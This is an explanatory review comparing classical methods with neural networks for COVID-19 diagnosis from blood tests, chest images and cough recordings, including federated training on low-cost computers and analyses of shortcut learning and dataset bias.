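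That makes about 6,000 trees. The team reported neither training times nor hardware, so they did not show that the deep forest takes less computing than a neural network. They took the scores for six neural networks from another group's paper, which used 18 blood values from 600 Brazilian patients. A network trained on so little data doesn't need a high-performance computer. The deep forest was slightly more accurate than the best of the six (94.0% against 92.3%), but it detected 66% of infections, compared with the network's 94%.

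The deep forest reached 99.5% accuracy with other sets of features from the Brazilian data. The team resampled the patients with replacement before splitting them into training and test sets, so copies of one patient could have ended up in both, which would raise the score without improving the model.

A model that needs little computing power to train helps only hospitals that train their own. Other hospitals only have to run an existing model, and computing power rarely prevents that. In New Delhi, the Wuhan decision tree couldn't be used for most patients because they were missing the blood tests it required.

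### A neural network in four kilobytes of memory

Velichko and colleagues looked at the computing resources needed to run a model. They wanted a device that could give a diagnosis in a mobile laboratory without an internet connection, so they used an Arduino Nano 33 IoT, a small circuit board with 32 kilobytes of working memory. They ran a neural network called LogNNet on it. Huyut and Velichko (2022) had already applied LogNNet to the same 5,296 Turkish patients in *Diagnosis and Prognosis of COVID-19 Disease Using Routine Blood Values*.

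An ordinary network stores all its weights. LogNNet's first layer multiplies the 51 blood values by a grid of about 2,600 numbers, but it does not store the grid. A formula generates the numbers one after another:

next number = (68 − 93 × current number) mod 9276

Here "mod" means the remainder after division. The board stores only the three constants and a starting value, and recalculates the grid for every patient. The later layers have about 1,060 ordinary weights, which the team calculated beforehand on a powerful computer and copied to the board.

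Huyut and Velichko estimated that storing the whole network would take 13.7 kilobytes, and that regenerating the grid would cut this to about 3.3 kilobytes. On the board, the program used 4,350 bytes and took about a tenth of a second per patient.

It classified 99.7% of patients correctly, but that figure means little. Huyut and Velichko found that a single cut-off on LDL cholesterol classified 96.5% of the same patients correctly, and no known effect of the disease would explain this. The memory and timing figures are still useful, although a harder problem might need a larger network.

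Velichko and colleagues also timed 13 common methods on a desktop computer. The table shows five of them:

| Method | Training time | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 1.5 seconds | 1.2 microseconds |
| Neural network (multilayer perceptron) | 4.0 seconds | 2.2 microseconds |
| Gradient boosting | 6.4 seconds | 11.6 microseconds |
| Random forest | 13.2 seconds | 21.9 microseconds |
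| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 222.4 seconds | 43.2 microseconds |

The neural network trained faster than gradient boosting and made predictions about five times as fast. All these times are tiny compared with the hour of automatic tuning that the team gave each method. The team considered gradient boosting the more demanding model, contrary to the usual argument that classical models need less computing, so their proposed system runs it on a cloud server and the neural network on the small board.

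### Why images cost more

A neural network has to do far more arithmetic on images. The Oxford network has 27 inputs, ten hidden nodes (units between the input and the output) and one output. It learns 291 numbers and does 280 multiplications per prediction. One three-by-three kernel sliding across an image of 224 by 224 pixels does about 450,000 multiplications, and each layer of a convolutional network has dozens of kernels. The 16.8 million weights between two layers of VGG16 would fill 67 megabytes at the usual four bytes each, about 2,000 times the Arduino's memory. Training repeats this work for every image in every pass through the data, so teams that train image networks use graphics processors.

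Even so, a team with little computing power did not have to use the biggest networks. *Comparing different deep learning architectures for classification of chest radiographs* tested 16 networks on COVID-19 X-rays. An 18-layer network had an AUROC of 0.995, and a 152-layer network of the same design had 0.997. Such high scores leave little room for improvement, so the difference could be greater on harder images.

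### The Oxford test on £45 computers

The best evidence on the computing requirements of models that use blood tests comes from Soltan and colleagues, who retrained the Oxford screening test in 2024. Their main aim was to protect patients' privacy. Hospitals are often reluctant to send patient records elsewhere, so the team used federated learning, in which each hospital trains a model on its own computer and shares only the model's weights.

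They installed the software on Raspberry Pi 4 computers, which are about the size of a bank card and cost £45 to £85. Hospital groups in Birmingham, Portsmouth and Bedfordshire ran their own, and the university ran the one for Oxford. A server in a commercial data centre coordinated them.

Oxford, Birmingham and Portsmouth trained the models. Their records covered 1,772 infected patients from the first wave (816, 439 and 517 respectively) and 129,169 patients from before the pandemic. The software matched each infected patient with ten earlier patients of similar age and the same sex and ethnicity, so it used only a fraction of the pre-pandemic records. The inputs were vital signs and routine blood tests, as in CURIAL-Lab, the earlier boosted-tree version.

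No patient data left the sites during training. During testing, the team copied only Bedfordshire's records to the server, to check that the Raspberry Pi had calculated the results correctly.

### How federated averaging works

The team trained two models in this way. One was a logistic regression, which has 28 numbers to learn (a weight for each of the 27 inputs and a constant). The other was the ten-node network. In both cases the procedure was:

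1. Each training site starts with random weights and trains the model on its own patients. The logistic regression goes through the data five times. The network goes through it up to 50 times and stops early if its AUROC on held-out patients has not improved for 15 passes.
2. Each site sends its weights to the server, along with its decision threshold and test results.
3. The server averages the sites' weights to make one shared model.
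4. The server sends the shared model back, and it replaces each site's own version.
5. The sites train again from the shared weights. The whole cycle runs 150 times.

In the standard form of the method, a site with more patients counts for more in the average:

w = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

where:

- w is a weight in the shared model.
- wₖ is the same weight after training at site k.
- nₖ is the number of training patients at site k, and n is the total across all sites.

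Suppose Oxford returns a weight of −1.2 for eosinophils, Birmingham −0.8 and Portsmouth −1.0. Oxford had 46% of the infected patients, Birmingham 25% and Portsmouth 29%. Because of the matching, each site's share of all training patients was about the same as its share of infected patients. The shared weight is then 0.46 × −1.2 + 0.25 × −0.8 + 0.29 × −1.0, or about −1.04.

Frequent averaging matters for the network because two networks trained separately from different random weights can use their hidden nodes for different things. Averaging node 3 in one with node 3 in the other would then produce a meaningless result. Resetting every version to the same weights after each round keeps them similar enough to average.

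### What the shared models achieved

The team tested the models on patients from the second wave. In this table, a local model is one that a single site trained before any averaging, and a shared model is the result of all 150 rounds:

| Test hospital | Logistic regression, local | Logistic regression, shared | Network, local | Network, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.685 | 0.829 | 0.574 | 0.872 |
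| Portsmouth | 0.731 | 0.865 | 0.622 | 0.876 |
| Bedfordshire | – | 0.878 | – | 0.917 |

Bedfordshire supplied no training data, so it has no local models, and the scores there are a true external validation. The local network in Oxford was only a little better than guessing. At its decision threshold it wrongly flagged 79% of uninfected patients, compared with 21% for the shared network.

The University of Oxford announced that federated training improved the model's performance by 27.6%. That figure is the network's average AUROC increase at Oxford and Portsmouth, 0.276; the average increase for logistic regression was 0.139. The shared network clearly outperformed the shared logistic regression at Oxford and Bedfordshire, but the difference at Portsmouth could easily have been due to chance.

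Each round, including testing, took about 20 seconds for logistic regression and 30 seconds for the network. At that rate, a computer costing less than £100 can complete 150 rounds in about 50 minutes for logistic regression and 75 minutes for the network. A shortage of computing power was therefore not a good reason to avoid a neural network of this size, though Soltan and colleagues say that image and language models might need more powerful hardware.

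People did most of the remaining work. Staff at each hospital had to extract the records and follow a specification so that test names and units matched. Some also had to change firewall rules. When connections dropped, the team had to restart the process. Training a classical model across several hospitals would involve the same work.

### Did the improvement come from more patients?

Soltan and colleagues concluded that access to data, not computing power, had limited the models' performance. They suggested that the network gained more than logistic regression because deep networks need large amounts of data. The comparison does not establish this explanation, because the shared models also had far more training.

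The local logistic regression made five passes through Oxford's data, while the shared one made 750 passes through each site's data over 150 rounds. The local network made at most 50 passes and the shared network up to 7,500. The shared logistic regression stopped improving after about ten rounds, or 50 passes, which suggests that five passes were too few for the local one. The shared network needed 75 to 100 rounds to level off on the second-wave patients.

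The network's settings also slowed its training. Its training algorithm, Adam, changes each weight by roughly 0.0001 per step, so moving a weight by 0.5 takes about 5,000 steps. To prevent overfitting, the team used dropout, which switches off a random half of the hidden nodes at each step. The network had only ten hidden nodes, so each batch of patients trained about five of them.

The paper does not include a fairer test, in which each site would have trained alone for 150 rounds without averaging. The team gave the shared model an extra round of training on one hospital's patients, which changed its AUROC by less than 0.01, but that model had already been trained on data from all three sites.

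Oxford also had enough patients to train a reasonable model. After the team held back a fifth of them, about 650 infected patients remained for 27 features, or 24 per feature. That is more than twice the usual minimum of ten and over three times what the team had for its first models in 2020. Its logistic regression that year had an AUROC of 0.897 in cross-validation on blood tests alone. Cross-validation with pre-pandemic patients is an easier test than the second wave, but that difference is unlikely to explain a drop to 0.685.

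Better evidence comes from Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*. They trained a neural network on Oxford's data alone and tested it on the second wave there. Its AUROC was 0.878, close to the shared network's 0.872 and far above the local network's 0.574. They used 556 infected patients for training, fewer than the local network had. The main difference was that Yang and colleagues tuned their network's settings, including the number of nodes, the learning rate and dropout.

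The two tests differed in that Yang's second-wave data began a month earlier and the network left out the two oxygen-related inputs. Yang's team also rescaled the test patients' values using those patients' own averages, which might have helped slightly. These differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of 0.30.

In the same study, Yang and colleagues trained networks separately at the other hospitals. Even the Bedfordshire network, trained on only 85 infected patients, reached 0.902 on other patients from the same hospital, though the interval is wide (0.826 to 0.978) because only 29 of those test patients were infected. A network trained on the combined data from all four groups did no better than networks borrowed unchanged from a single other hospital, and it did slightly worse at three of the four groups.

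A later study points the same way. Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, developed a method for making predictions fairer across ethnic groups. As a baseline they trained an ordinary neural network on Oxford data only. This table compares it with the other models on second-wave patients:

| Model | Hospitals that supplied training data | AUROC at Oxford | AUROC at Bedfordshire |
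|---|---|---|---|
| Network, local (2024) | Oxford | 0.574 | – |
| Network, shared (2024) | Oxford, Birmingham, Portsmouth | 0.872 | 0.917 |
| Network (2022) | Oxford | 0.878 | – |
| Network (2023) | Oxford | 0.866 | 0.894 |
| XGBoost, CURIAL-Lab (2022) | Oxford | 0.878 | 0.881 |

The local network from 2024 is the outlier. At Oxford, the other models are all within 0.012 of each other, whichever method the team used and however many hospitals supplied the data. Most of the gain from federated training therefore probably came from finishing the training, and very little came from extra patients.

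There may still be a smaller benefit at Bedfordshire, where Soltan and colleagues report that the shared network scored 0.917 and CURIAL-Lab scored 0.881. But the two models differ in both algorithm and training data, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of each. Bedfordshire also had only about 145 infected patients, and the confidence intervals overlap (0.893 to 0.942 and 0.851 to 0.912). The Oxford-only network from 2023 scored between the two models.

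These networks are also about as small as neural networks get. Soltan and colleagues call theirs a deep neural network, but Yang and colleagues use "shallow" for a network with the same number of hidden layers. The results don't show how a much larger network would perform on the same tables of blood tests.

Federated learning gave the team a practical reason to move away from XGBoost. Every hospital's copy of a neural network or logistic regression has the same structure, so a server can average the weights. Boosted trees trained at two hospitals may split on different blood values at different cut-offs, so a server can't average them this way. Federated gradient boosting exists, but hospitals have to exchange summaries of their data while they build each tree.

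## Chest X-rays and CT scans: hand-designed features against deep networks

In Oxford, neural networks and boosted trees performed almost equally well on blood tests. On chest images, deep networks usually beat classical methods, and 254 of the 320 imaging papers from the first nine months of 2020 used them. But most teams tested on images from the same collections as their training data, and some networks with near-perfect scores did little better than guessing on images from other hospitals.

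### Turning a scan into a table

To use a classical method on scans, a team first has to turn each one into a row of numbers. Researchers call this radiomics. Fang, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Post-COVID Highlights*, review the approach, which has four steps:

1. Outline the lungs, or only the diseased patches inside them. A radiologist can do this by hand, or software can do it automatically.
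2. Measure the outlined area. The features may describe its size and shape, its density or its texture.
3. Discard most of the features, because a few hundred patients cannot support hundreds of them. Among the better-documented CT papers with hand-designed features, the final models kept between 4 and 39.
4. Train a classical method, such as logistic regression, on the features that are left.

The local binary pattern, a common texture feature, compares each pixel with its eight neighbours, writing 1 for a neighbour at least as bright and 0 for a darker one. If a pixel has a brightness of 100 and its neighbours, read clockwise, are 120, 130, 125, 110, 90, 80, 85 and 95, the result is 11110000, which is the pattern of an edge. The software counts how often each pattern occurs in the image. Of the 256 possible patterns, 58 switch between 0 and 1 no more than twice around the circle, and these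 describe edges, corners, spots and flat areas. Grouping the other 198 together gives 59 counts per image.

Other features are closer to what a radiologist would describe. In *Machine Learning Automatically Detects COVID-19 using Chest CTs*, Mortani Barbosa, Georgescu and colleagues (2020) computed 32 of them from scans at 16 centres in North America and Europe. CT measures density on a fixed scale, in Hounsfield units, on which air is about −1,000 and water is 0. The team could therefore define a hazy "ground-glass" patch as an abnormal area with an average density below −200, and calculate what share of the lung it filled. They then removed the least useful features step by step until six remained, which described the disease much as radiologists describe typical COVID-19 pneumonia. The six were the share of the lung with any abnormal patches, the share with ground-glass, two measures of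 how much disease lay near the lung's outer edge, and the share in each lower lobe.

In this study, one neural network outlined the lungs and another outlined the abnormal patches, so even the classical models depended on deep learning for their inputs.

### Starting from a network trained on photographs

A convolutional network takes the pixels directly, so nobody has to choose which image features to measure. Wan, Zhou and Zhang (2021), in *An Interpretation Architecture for Deep Learning Models*, used AlexNet, a network with 60 million weights already trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They replaced its last layer with one that had two outputs, for images with and without COVID-19 lesions, and continued the training on CT images.

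Those images came from 285 patients at one Wuhan hospital, so the network had about 210,000 weights per patient. That would be far too few patients to train it from random weights, but here training only had to adjust weights that were already useful.

Wan and colleagues said they used a pretrained network because they lacked labelled medical images. Bao and colleagues had avoided deep learning because of a similar shortage, but their data were a table of blood values, for which pretraining on photographs was little use.

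Reviewers have since given other reasons to prefer deep networks. According to Fang and colleagues, outlining lesions accurately takes specialists a lot of time. A deep network can learn from whole images labelled only as infected or not, so a team can skip that work. Teams using deep learning also had more ways to cope with a small dataset, such as generating synthetic images or training partly on unlabelled ones. Teams with hand-designed features could do little except cut the number of features or combine several models. Radiomics researchers also never agreed on which features identify COVID-19, so it makes sense to let a network learn them. Fang and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to differences in how teams chose and outlined lesions, and partly to extremely small datasets.

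Some teams with very few images relied on pretraining. Caliman Sturdza, Filip and colleagues (2025) call pretraining the default approach in *Deep Learning Network Selection and Optimized Information Fusion for Enhanced COVID-19 Detection* and cite a study by Narin and colleagues that reached 98% accuracy with 50 infected and 50 normal X-rays. It is unclear how much of such a score comes from the pretraining. To use networks pretrained on photographs, many teams also shrank their images to the networks' input size of 224 by 224 pixels, which removed fine detail that a radiologist would have had.

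### Direct comparisons

Wan and colleagues compared their network with a support vector machine trained on the 59 local binary pattern counts. They also tried a mixture, in which the support vector machine used 9,216 features taken from inside the trained network. The results come from five-fold cross-validation on 6,233 images:

| Features | Classifier | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
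| Local binary pattern | Support vector machine | 86.45% | 88.90% | 83.36% |
| From AlexNet | Support vector machine | 93.26% | 91.43% | 95.61% |
| From AlexNet | AlexNet | 94.75% | 93.22% | 96.69% |

The network beat the fully classical method by 8.3 percentage points. Changing only the features accounted for 6.8 of those points, so the features mattered much more than the final classifier.

The size of the lead is less certain than the table suggests. A single texture feature represents radiomics poorly, because radiomics usually combines many kinds of feature. The dataset has about 22 images per patient, and the team did not report splitting it by patient. If one patient's images were in both the training and test sets, a network with 60 million weights could recognise that patient's lungs far more easily than a method with 59 numbers could.

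The CT study by Mortani Barbosa and colleagues was a harder test because many of the uninfected patients had other lung diseases. The team trained three models on 2,063 scans and tested them on 200. The first was a random forest on the six readable features. The second was a logistic regression on all 32 features, and the third was a deep network that took the whole three-dimensional scan, with everything outside the lungs blanked out, together with a map of the abnormal patches. The table shows how many scans of each kind the models classified correctly:

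| Model | AUROC | COVID-19 (100) | Interstitial lung disease (33) | Other pneumonia (33) | Normal (34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 6 features | 0.75 | 86 | 12 | 14 | 34 |
| Logistic regression, 32 features | 0.83 | 74 | 22 | 23 | 34 |
| Deep network | 0.93 | 90 | 30 | 21 | 32 |

The deep network classified 173 of the 200 scans correctly (86.5%) and the logistic regression 153 (76.5%), a gap of 10 points. A later review of imaging models reported a gap of 5 points, possibly from another version of the paper. The network was better overall, but its advantage came entirely from patients with COVID-19 and those with interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. It did slightly worse than the logistic regression on other kinds of pneumonia, which a doctor in 2020 would have found hardest to tell apart from COVID-19. Both models wrongly flagged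 about a third of those patients.

The logistic regression was also much harder to interpret than an ordinary one, because the team first passed the 32 features through 2,000 small boosted trees and used the results as its inputs. This technique usually turns every end point of every tree into a column, which here could mean up to 16,000 columns. Mortani Barbosa and colleagues acknowledged that some interpretability was lost. The model that a doctor could follow used six features and had an AUROC of 0.75.

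The study's design favored all three models. The team excluded 148 infected patients, 12% of the original group, because their scans showed little or no abnormality. If the deep network had missed all such patients, its sensitivity would have been about 79% instead of 90%. The team also chose each model's decision threshold on the same 200 scans they used to score it.

Geography was a possible confounder. In the training data, 75% of the European scans came from infected patients, compared with 17% of the North American ones, and every normal scan was North American. The test results suggest that the deep network did not rely mainly on geography. It classified 30 of the 33 patients with interstitial lung disease as uninfected, although 25 of them were European, and it must have detected at least 44 of the 54 infected North Americans.

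The team also used the same 200 scans to test a deep network trained elsewhere. The network, released by Harmon and colleagues, had an AUROC of 0.74 without retraining, about the same as the random forest with six features. A different published design reached 0.90 after the team retrained it on their own scans.

### Designs that mix images, clinical data and classical methods

Mei and colleagues (2020) combined CT scans with clinical information. According to Fang and colleagues, the study included 419 infected patients and 486 others. A convolutional network combined the slices of each patient's scan into a set of features. A multilayer perceptron, a neural network of fully connected layers, then classified patients using those features and the clinical ones. Reviewers have counted the model as classical because a separate classifier works on a table of features, but both parts are neural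 networks.

The model had an AUROC of 0.92. Mortani Barbosa and colleagues criticised Mei's team for giving too little detail about what the uninfected patients' scans showed. In their own tests, all three of their models correctly classified nearly every normal scan but struggled with pneumonia, so a comparison group with many normal scans would raise the score considerably. Another review listed Mei's study among those with large demographic differences between the infected and uninfected groups. Adding clinical data that include age can make that problem worse, because the model then receives the age difference directly.

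A later example is MultiCOVID, which Hardy-Werbin and colleagues built in 2023 to distinguish COVID-19 from heart failure, other pneumonia and healthy lungs using chest X-rays and blood tests. Caliman Sturdza and colleagues report an accuracy of 84% and an AUROC of about 0.92, better than expert radiologists reading the X-rays. Narin's team got a higher accuracy, 98% from 100 X-rays, but MultiCOVID's four groups are a more realistic test because they include heart failure and other pneumonia.

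Other teams used a network to extract features and a classical method to classify the images, partly to save computing power. Giełczyk, Marciniak and colleagues (2022), in *A Novel Lightweight Approach to COVID-19 Diagnostics Based on Chest X-ray Images*, extracted 57 features with a small convolutional network and passed them to four tree-based methods. Two of these, XGBoost and LightGBM (another form of gradient boosting), classified every test image correctly. The team preferred LightGBM because it trained in 132 milliseconds, compared with 242 for XGBoost, and gave energy use as a reason for the design.

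The dataset was 60 X-rays from a Polish hospital, and the team set aside six of them (10%) for testing. A model that is right only 61% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all six right. The team enlarged the training set of 48 X-rays with slightly rotated, noisy or shrunken copies, and acknowledged that these might introduce bias.

The saving in computing is also doubtful, because the times are for the trees alone and the convolutional network that produces their input does most of the arithmetic. If the network's pooling steps shrink the image in the usual way, its last layer connects about a million values to 57 units, which takes roughly 60 million weights, about as many as AlexNet has. The team also ran everything on a graphics processor.

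### How well the two families documented and tested their models

Reviewers checked whether the 320 imaging papers described their methods well enough for someone else to reproduce them. About 15% of the deep learning papers passed (37 of 254), compared with 36% of the classical ones (25 of 69, including two that used both approaches).

Those rates are not comparable because the reviewers used a different checklist for each family. Deep learning papers had to satisfy eight mandatory items, while classical papers needed only six points out of 36, along with basic details such as where the data came from. The reviewers said the deep learning checklist was harder to satisfy. Of the rejected deep learning papers, 61% did not properly explain how they chose the final model, and 58% did not explain how they prepared the images. Of the rejected classical papers, 61% had gaps in how they validated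 the model, and 52% had gaps in how they reduced the number of features.

The two families were about equal on external validation, which is a fairer comparison. Among the papers that passed, 8 of the 37 deep learning papers and 6 of the 25 classical ones tested their model on outside data. One deep learning team that claimed external validation had used a collection that already contained its training images. Only four of the 25 classical papers reported calibration, although many used logistic regression, which produces probabilities that are easy to check.

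The two families did differ in whether reviewers could examine a model's inputs. The reviewers tried to judge the risk that the features were biased, for example because somebody had assessed them while knowing the diagnosis. For 38 of the 62 papers they could not tell, because the features came from inside a deep network and did not correspond to anything with a name. They rated the risk as low in 20 papers that had defined their features in advance, and as high in the remaining four, where someone had assessed the features while knowing the outcome. Hand-designed features are therefore easier to audit, but a person can also influence them.

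Of the 62 papers, 55 had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, and the other seven had an unclear risk in at least one. The reviewers judged none of the models fit for clinical use.

### Networks that recognised the hospital

Much of the bias came from the choice of uninfected patients. Sixteen of the 62 papers took their comparison X-rays from a public collection of children aged one to five. The infected patients were mostly adults, so a network could score very well by telling small ribcages from large ones.

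Maguolo and Nanni showed that some results depended little on the lungs. They removed the lung area from X-rays in two popular public collections, one of them the children's, and trained a network on what was left. The network could identify which collection an image came from, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.9997, and could detect COVID-19 with an AUROC of 0.68.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined the problem in more detail at the University of Washington. They audited hundreds of models, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The university's Allen School (2021) describes the design, which had three parts:

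1. The team put together a training set in the same way as the published studies, with the infected and uninfected patients coming from different sources, and trained several convolutional networks on it.
2. They tested the networks on images held back from the same sources, and then on a second dataset that stood in for new hospitals.
3. They used two methods to find out which parts of the images the networks relied on. One was saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the output. The other was a generative adversarial network, which can alter an X-ray so that it looks like one from the other group, and so show what separates the groups.

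The networks did well on held-out images from the original sources, but their accuracy fell by half on the second dataset. The maps highlighted the corners of the image, the position of the patient and the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark left and right. These features are shortcuts because they differ between hospitals and have no direct connection with infection.

Janizek describes confounding as worst-case when all the infected patients come from one source and all the uninfected patients from another, as in Bao's blood-test study. Some methods reduce a confounder's effect when source and infection are partly linked, but they fail when the link is perfect, because the data contain no infected patients from the second source to learn from.

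The team then reversed the experiment, training on the second dataset, whose images all came from one region. They expected less confounding in this dataset, but performance on outside images fell by a similar amount. DeGrave thought hospitals rarely or never used such models on patients. At least one model, COVID-Net, did reach several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for care or only for research.

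### Shortcuts inside the lungs

Cropping or blanking out the edges of an X-ray removes the letters and corners but not differences in contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray machine, its settings and the manufacturer's image processing. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for these differences.

Researchers randomly split 46,894 normal X-rays, taken at a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2016, before COVID-19 existed, into two halves. They changed the sharpness of one half and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Because the split was random, the halves differed systematically only in sharpness, so the network could learn nothing else. They trained a second network the same way for contrast, then ran both on COVID-19 datasets. If either network can separate infected from uninfected patients,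 the dataset contains a difference in sharpness or contrast that a diagnostic model could use as a shortcut.

On COVIDx, a large public collection that many deep learning teams used, the sharpness network separated infected from uninfected patients with an AUROC of 0.84, and the contrast network reached 0.81. On three collections that medical researchers put together, the networks scored between 0.45 and 0.56, close to guessing.

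Zhang and colleagues also trained two ordinary COVID-19 classifiers on datasets of similar size. One used COVIDx. The other used X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals in the same months. The table gives their AUROCs on held-back images from the same source and on three outside collections:

| Training images | Same source | Wisconsin | Spain, 11 hospitals | MIDRC, many institutions |
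|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The network with the perfect score was close to useless at other sites, while the one with the modest score worked about as well at every site. Both were deep networks, so the difference came from the training images. An AUROC of 0.78 may be near the limit for chest X-rays, since many infected patients show few or no signs of the disease on an X-ray.

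### Whether hand-designed features would have escaped

A classical model that measures only the inside of the lungs cannot use a letter in the corner of the image. This protection comes from outlining the lungs, which nearly all of the better-documented deep learning papers on CT also did. But in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux gave a deep network only the segmented lungs and still found signs of bias from the source of the images.

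Hand-designed features would have offered little protection against the other shortcuts. Features that measure the size or shape of the lungs would separate small children from adults at least as easily as a network does. Many texture and brightness features measure the qualities that differ between X-ray machines. The local binary pattern is a partial exception, because a uniform change in contrast doesn't alter which neighbouring pixels are brighter, but blurring or sharpening an image does change the pattern. Reviewers of the imaging papers warned that classical models were at particular risk if contributors of public images had compressed them more heavily for one group of patients than for the other.

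Some classical studies also had poorly matched comparison groups. Reviewers listed 12 papers for large demographic differences between infected and uninfected patients, and two of these used hand-designed features.

Features like the six in the CT study, which measure how much of the lung is abnormal and where, were probably the safest. They have a medical meaning and use a fixed physical scale, the Hounsfield scale, so differences between scanners affect them less. But they also scored worst, partly because they discard the texture that helped the deep network recognise interstitial lung disease. The same approach would be harder with X-rays, which have no equivalent of the Hounsfield scale.

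Hand-designed features make a shortcut easier to notice, since a doctor would question a COVID-19 model that relied mostly on lung height. None of the studies above trained a classical model on a flawed dataset such as COVIDx and then tested it at other hospitals, so none directly measured how far its score would have fallen.

### Heat maps as a check on deep networks

Deep learning teams usually tried to answer this concern with heat maps. The most common method, Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), starts from the last convolutional layer, which produces a stack of small grids, each with high values where it has detected some pattern. The map for a diagnosis is

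map = max(0, Σ αₖ × Aₖ)

where:

- Aₖ is the k-th grid.
- αₖ is the grid's weight, which is how much the score for that diagnosis rises, on average, when the values in the grid increase slightly.
- The maximum with zero removes areas that count against the diagnosis.

Suppose there are two grids, with weights of 0.5 and −0.4. Where their values are 3 and 2, the weighted sum is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, and the map highlights that position. Where the values are 1 and 4, the sum is 0.5 − 1.6 = −1.1, and the map shows nothing. The software then enlarges the map to cover the original image. In AlexNet the grids are 13 by 13, so the map is coarse.

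Wan and colleagues proposed that a doctor could use such a map to decide whether to trust a diagnosis. In 500 images, the highlighted area covered an average of 60% of the lesion area that radiologists had marked, which the team considered good. But this measure ignores highlighting outside the lesions, so a map that highlighted the entire image would score 100%.

Fang and colleagues are more sceptical. They point out that different methods can produce very different maps for the same network, and that the maps cannot show why a network chose COVID-19 over another pneumonia, since the lesions look alike and are in similar places. Contrast and sharpness affect the whole lung, so a network that relied on them could still produce a map centred on the lungs, which a doctor would find reassuring. Similarly, Bassi and Attux's maps matched the areas that radiologists considered important, although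 their network showed signs of bias from the source of the images.

Heat maps were more useful to DeGrave's team, who compared large numbers of them, than they are to a doctor with one patient and one map. Janizek said that a model may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that its problems become clear only over many. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, heat maps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model.

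### Newer and larger pretrained models

Researchers have since moved towards vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate every patch to every other one, whereas a convolutional network's early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images, so they generally depend even more on pretraining.

Caliman Sturdza and colleagues reviewed work from 2020 to 2024 and concluded that transformers match convolutional networks on COVID-19 images, and sometimes do better with a lot of training data or when moved to a different hospital. They also describe transformers as unusually efficient with small datasets, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about large ones. The evidence for these claims is weak, because the review counts COVIDx among the collections on which both kinds of network reached high accuracy, and a high score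 on held-back COVIDx images does not show that a model has learned to recognise the disease.

In the review, one pretrained network was 99.5% accurate on 1,020 CT images, while a study of 89,000 scans reported 92%. Caliman Sturdza and colleagues attribute the highest results to small, uniform test sets.

Newer designs can exploit shortcuts as easily as old ones. Zhang and colleagues built their sharpness and contrast detectors with five networks, from VGG16 (2014) to a transformer (2021) and a convolutional network (2022). All five detected the altered images perfectly. Because the team had trained them for this task, the result does not show whether a transformer would rely on the shortcut rather than signs of disease if both were available. Testing that would require training old and new models on the same flawed data, with fewer and fewer images, and scoring each version at outside hospitals.

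A team short of X-rays could also make them with a large image generator. Zhang and colleagues tested images from RoentGen, a model that produces realistic chest X-rays from written descriptions. Their contrast detector had an AUROC of 0.05 on 943 synthetic and 1,000 real normal X-rays, which is as informative as 0.95 because the detector ranked the two groups in reverse. If a team used such images to make up for a lack of infected patients, a classifier could learn to recognise synthetic images instead of COVID-19.

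## Cough and voice recordings

A phone can record a cough almost anywhere, and in 2020 several groups hoped that a model could detect COVID-19 from the sound. Like teams with chest images, they could either measure features and train a classical method on them, or train a deep network on a picture of the sound. Most had little data for either. In *The Use of Audio Signals for Detecting COVID-19*, Gómez Aleixandre, Elgendi and Menon (2022) reviewed 48 studies and found promising results in 13, several of them based on datasets smaller than 200. Support vector machines and convolutional networks did best.

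### Cambridge: simple classifiers on sound features

For *Exploring Automatic Diagnosis of COVID-19 from Crowdsourced Respiratory Sound Data* (2020), Brown, Han and colleagues collected recordings through a website and a phone app. Volunteers coughed, breathed deeply, read a sentence aloud and reported whether they had tested positive. By 22 May 2020, about 6,600 people had taken part, but only 235 had reported a positive test. After removing silent and noisy recordings, the team compared 141 cough and breathing samples from 62 infected people with 298 samples from 220 healthy people.

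They said they used classical methods because their dataset was moderate in size and because it was important to be able to explain a model that might affect public health. They pointed out that another team had trained a deep network on about 100 samples, and that deep networks often overfit such small datasets. They expected to try deep learning when they had more data.

The team measured 477 hand-designed features per recording. One of the simplest was the zero-crossing rate, which is how often the sound wave switches between positive and negative, and is higher for a hiss than for a hum. Most of the others came from mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). To calculate these, software cuts the recording into short frames and measures the energy at each frequency. It groups the frequencies into bands based roughly on the spacing of human hearing, takes logarithms, and summarises the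 shape of the result in a few numbers, 13 in this case. The team then calculated 11 statistics for each number over the whole recording, such as its average and maximum.

They also ran each recording through VGGish, a convolutional network that other researchers had trained on sound from YouTube, and kept 256 numbers from its output. The table shows the AUROC for three comparisons, the first using logistic regression as the classifier and the other two using a support vector machine.

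| Comparison | People (infected, uninfected) | Hand-designed features | VGGish features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected against healthy | 62, 220 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Infected with a cough against uninfected with a cough | 23, 29 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Infected with a cough against asthma with a cough | 23, 18 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

In the first two comparisons, the features from the deep network outperformed the hand-designed ones. That weakens the explainability argument, since doctors cannot interpret VGGish features. The scores are also uncertain. In the second comparison, the AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.18 across ten random splits, and for each comparison the team reported whichever type of sound and degree of compression had scored best.

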